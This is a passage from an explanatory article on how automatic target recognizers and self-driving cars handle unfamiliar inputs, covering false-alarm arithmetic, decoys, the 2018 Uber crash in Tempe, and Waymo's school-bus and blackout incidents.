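
where m is the average brightness of the background at that pixel. To flag one background pixel in a million, the software sets T at 13.8 times the average it has measured. Suppose, however, that the pixel lies on a strip of rough ground that is on average twice as bright as its surroundings. The probability is then e^(−6.9), or about one in a thousand. A million such pixels would produce about 1,000 false detections instead of one, although the software is working exactly as its designers intended.

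### How search area multiplies false alarms

Laboratories usually report false alarms as a share of the non-targets in a test. Field engineers need to know how many alarms an operator will receive, so for airborne sensors they usually count false alarms per square kilometre. A ground sensor may see to the horizon, which makes the area in view hard to define, so engineers count alarms per square degree of its view. A camera with a view 2 degrees wide and 1.5 degrees high covers 3 square degrees.

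In an invented example, an airborne recognizer detects 90% of targets and raises 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. There are ten targets, and only the size of the search area changes.

| Area searched | Targets detected | False alarms | Share of reports that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 km² | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 km² | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 km² | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

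The recognizer is equally good in every row. At one minute per report, the operator needs 10 minutes to check the reports from the smallest area and about 17 hours to check those from the largest.

Ground sensors have the same problem. At 0.01 false alarms per square degree, the camera with the 3-square-degree view would raise one false alarm in about every 33 views. But Ratches notes that soldiers in a city may have to watch about half of the full sphere around them, or roughly 20,600 square degrees. Scanning that whole area once would produce about 206 false alarms.

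Converting a laboratory false-alarm rate into false alarms per square kilometre requires knowing how many non-target objects in that area could trigger one. A recognizer that accepts 1% of non-targets would raise 0.05 false alarms per square kilometre in open desert with 5 such objects per square kilometre, and 5 in a town with 500.

The measured false-alarm rate depends partly on the counting rules. At 30 frames per second, a single rock in a video can cause 30 false alarms in a second, or one if testers count each object once. Very low rates are hard to verify. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, confirming a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre would require testers to identify every relevant object in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which isn't feasible. The state covers about 14,400 square kilometres, so even then they would expect only about 14 false alarms.

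### Decoys and other unknowns that an opponent chooses

Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian decoys resembling American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in a high number.

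These cases are mainly evidence of human misjudgment. Pilots and intelligence analysts chose the targets in Kosovo. In the Ukrainian account, Russian drones spotted the false launchers and sent their locations to the ships that carried the missiles. A cruise missile that hits its assigned coordinates has not misrecognized anything. We can't infer from these cases how often recognition software would have made the same mistake.

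Decoys can also help an opponent when the defender isn't sure what they are. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine. A defender who can't tell the decoys from armed drones quickly enough has to use time and ammunition on both.

A recognizer's test results can understate how often it will fail when an opponent chooses the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a recognizer accepts 5% of the unfamiliar objects that turn up by chance. An opponent can try 50 decoy designs, and if each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The opponent can then deploy 200 copies of a design that passed, and the recognizer may accept them all.

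Theorists have shown that every detector has some set of unknown inputs that would make it useless. A factory is unlikely to encounter that set by accident, but an opponent has a reason to look for it. Cost limits the search, as does how much the opponent can learn about the detector. A decoy that fools one sensor may fail against another.

Opponents can also use camouflage to make real targets look unfamiliar. If engineers respond to decoys by raising the threshold, the system will reject more camouflaged tanks. How to score decoys is also unsettled, since *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists detections on decoys as something each project may need to count separately. A recognizer that labels an inflatable tank "tank" may have matched the shape correctly but still given its user the wrong answer.

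### Target recognition software today

Ratches expected aided recognition to mature sooner than full automation, which might prove unattainable. In a 2020 book, Schachter reported that most recognizers still worked with a person who made the final decision. Schachter also complained that researchers had applied almost every available technique to the problem, but there were few large independent tests that could show which works best.

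Deep networks have since greatly raised laboratory scores, but the difficulties the Army met in the field remain open problems. In the 2026 version of their review, Zhou and colleagues describe using radar recognizers in real operations as still challenging. Buildings and dense vegetation can hide a target's signal, its appearance changes under camouflage or partial cover, and an opponent may jam the radar. The systems also need to handle new types of target, and they may have to run on the limited computers aboard a drone or satellite.

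The newer datasets are much larger than MSTAR and include images in which the software has to find the targets. They still contain far more targets per image than a typical search would. SARDet-100k, for instance, has 116,598 images and 245,653 labelled objects, or about two per image.

Zhou and colleagues list the false-alarm rate as a common measure and define it as the share of non-targets wrongly accepted. They report that researchers now most often use average precision, which summarizes the share of reported detections that are correct at different detection rates. Neither measure gives the number of alarms a commander should expect per square kilometre of a particular town.

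### Declared limits for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars try to avoid some unfamiliar inputs by limiting where and when the cars operate. They define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the system to work, which covers permitted speeds, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions. The idea entered US federal policy in 2016.

In 2018, Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route restriction, while the person in the car was responsible for following limits such as those on weather.

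These limits restrict the setting but not what appears in it. The domain included dry city streets at night and anyone who walked across them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the Uber cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had classified her as she walked across the car's path.

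| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
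| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system could reject an input by labelling it "other", meaning an unknown object, and it did so several times, but it then handled the object unsafely. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded the object's past positions each time the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving towards the car's lane.

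Pedestrians were a known class, so the label "other" was a mistake. But the system would have treated an unfamiliar object the same way. A system can track an object's movement without identifying it, and Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking record when an object's label changes.

When the system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for another second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. At 43 mph, a car covers about 63 feet in that time. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

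The operator was meant to be the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The system sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked recordings of their behavior. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had made the job more demanding and taken away a layer of protection.

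### School buses in Austin

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had failed to stop for one. Investigators named the case *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

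Waymo recalled the software that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, no collisions had occurred. The defect could make cars pass a stopped bus after slowing or stopping for it, so they had often responded correctly at first.

In January 2026, a car with an automated driving system stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

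When the car was uncertain, it stopped and asked a worker, which is close to how rejection should work. The error occurred because the worker answered incorrectly and the car acted on the answer. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the worker gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall's software update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. This is good evidence that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the later period was longer and the case had drawn more attention.

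School buses are also a familiar kind of object with a well-defined rule, so these failures are better evidence of how a system handles uncertainty than of whether it can detect a new class.

### When every car asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars wait at the junction until the worker responds.

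Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

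Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop where the car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority published an account of a city hearing in March 2026. It puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. It also lists 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

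The overload also affected people trying to clear the streets. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that workers may need to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

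An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 10 remote workers, who can each answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once every 160 minutes, 5 requests arrive per minute and the workers can keep up. In a power cut, each moving car might ask every 40 minutes, so 20 requests arrive per minute at first. The queue grows until 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped and waiting about 40 minutes each. It then stops growing because the 400 cars still moving send only 10 requests a minute, which the workers can handle.

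The requests came at the same time because the cars faced the same unfamiliar conditions. A company that plans its staffing around separate incidents can be badly understaffed when one event affects the whole fleet. This problem gets worse as a fleet grows, and Waymo acknowledged that it had set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet. According to SFCTA, the company declined at the hearing to disclose how many remote workers it had per car.

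### Better rejection, tighter limits or human help

After each of these failures, the developer could improve the software's judgment, keep the cars out of the difficult conditions, or rely on people to handle those conditions.

After the power cut, Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars contact remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a blackout. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a product director explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact staff at junctions with dark signals. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The system can now treat a blackout as a familiar situation, which should prevent a similar queue of requests. But when a car misjudges a dark junction, there may no longer be a person to catch the mistake. The fix also covers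 only blackouts, so a different citywide event could still cause a surge in requests.

Tighter operating limits can work sooner because engineers don't have to solve the recognition problem first. In 2026 Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, even after detecting that the lane may be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. Another NHTSA notice records that the company restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

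Limits like these depend on a condition that the company can recognize in advance, such as heavy rain or a type of road, and they reduce the company's business. In Austin the dangerous periods were easy to identify, and the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent for NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. The district had by then documented 19 incidents. Waymo refused the request, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service once it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic laws, and suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

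Restricting a system to a domain can also fail when conditions inside that domain change. San Francisco's streets were inside Waymo's domain at noon on December 20, but the power cut changed them while hundreds of its cars were on the road. Waymo had to bring those cars to a safe stop, which was harder than keeping them at the depot would have been.

Human help is the most flexible response, since a person may understand a situation that nobody planned for. It works best if requests are rare, the person has time to look, and the car can wait safely. The car in Austin could wait, but the person helping it gave the wrong answer. In Tempe there was almost no time, and the operator wasn't watching. Inattention is also a problem in ordinary cars with partial automation. In March 2026 the NTSB found that drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise,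 Ford's driver-assistance system.

When a system rejects unfamiliar inputs more accurately, people get fewer unnecessary questions and have more time for the important ones. But the system also needs a safe response to the inputs it rejects. Stopping may be enough for a slow delivery robot, while a robotaxi that stops at a dark junction can block an ambulance.

### What incident records leave out

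Records of failures rarely include cases where a system correctly recognized an unfamiliar input. For example, a regulator's files don't usually include a car that slowed for an odd object, avoided it and drove on. We therefore can't calculate how often these systems recognize unfamiliar inputs.

The failure rate behind the 19 incidents in Austin depends on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met there. It would be about one in ten if they had met 200, and about one in 1,000 if they had met 20,000. Total mileage isn't a good substitute for the number of encounters, because most miles don't involve a school bus.

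The count of failures is incomplete too. When NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought there had probably been other, unreported incidents. Incidents involving school buses may be unusually well recorded, since the bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. Most unfamiliar objects have no camera, so if a car misidentifies one and nothing happens, there may be no record.

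Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is more useful than most because it includes successes. But the company hasn't published how many of those crossings involved a request for confirmation, how often the worker disagreed with the car, or how many cars crossed when they should have waited. Even the count of long stops is hard to interpret because, as Waymo told the commission, experts must review each stop to determine whether the car needed the help it received.
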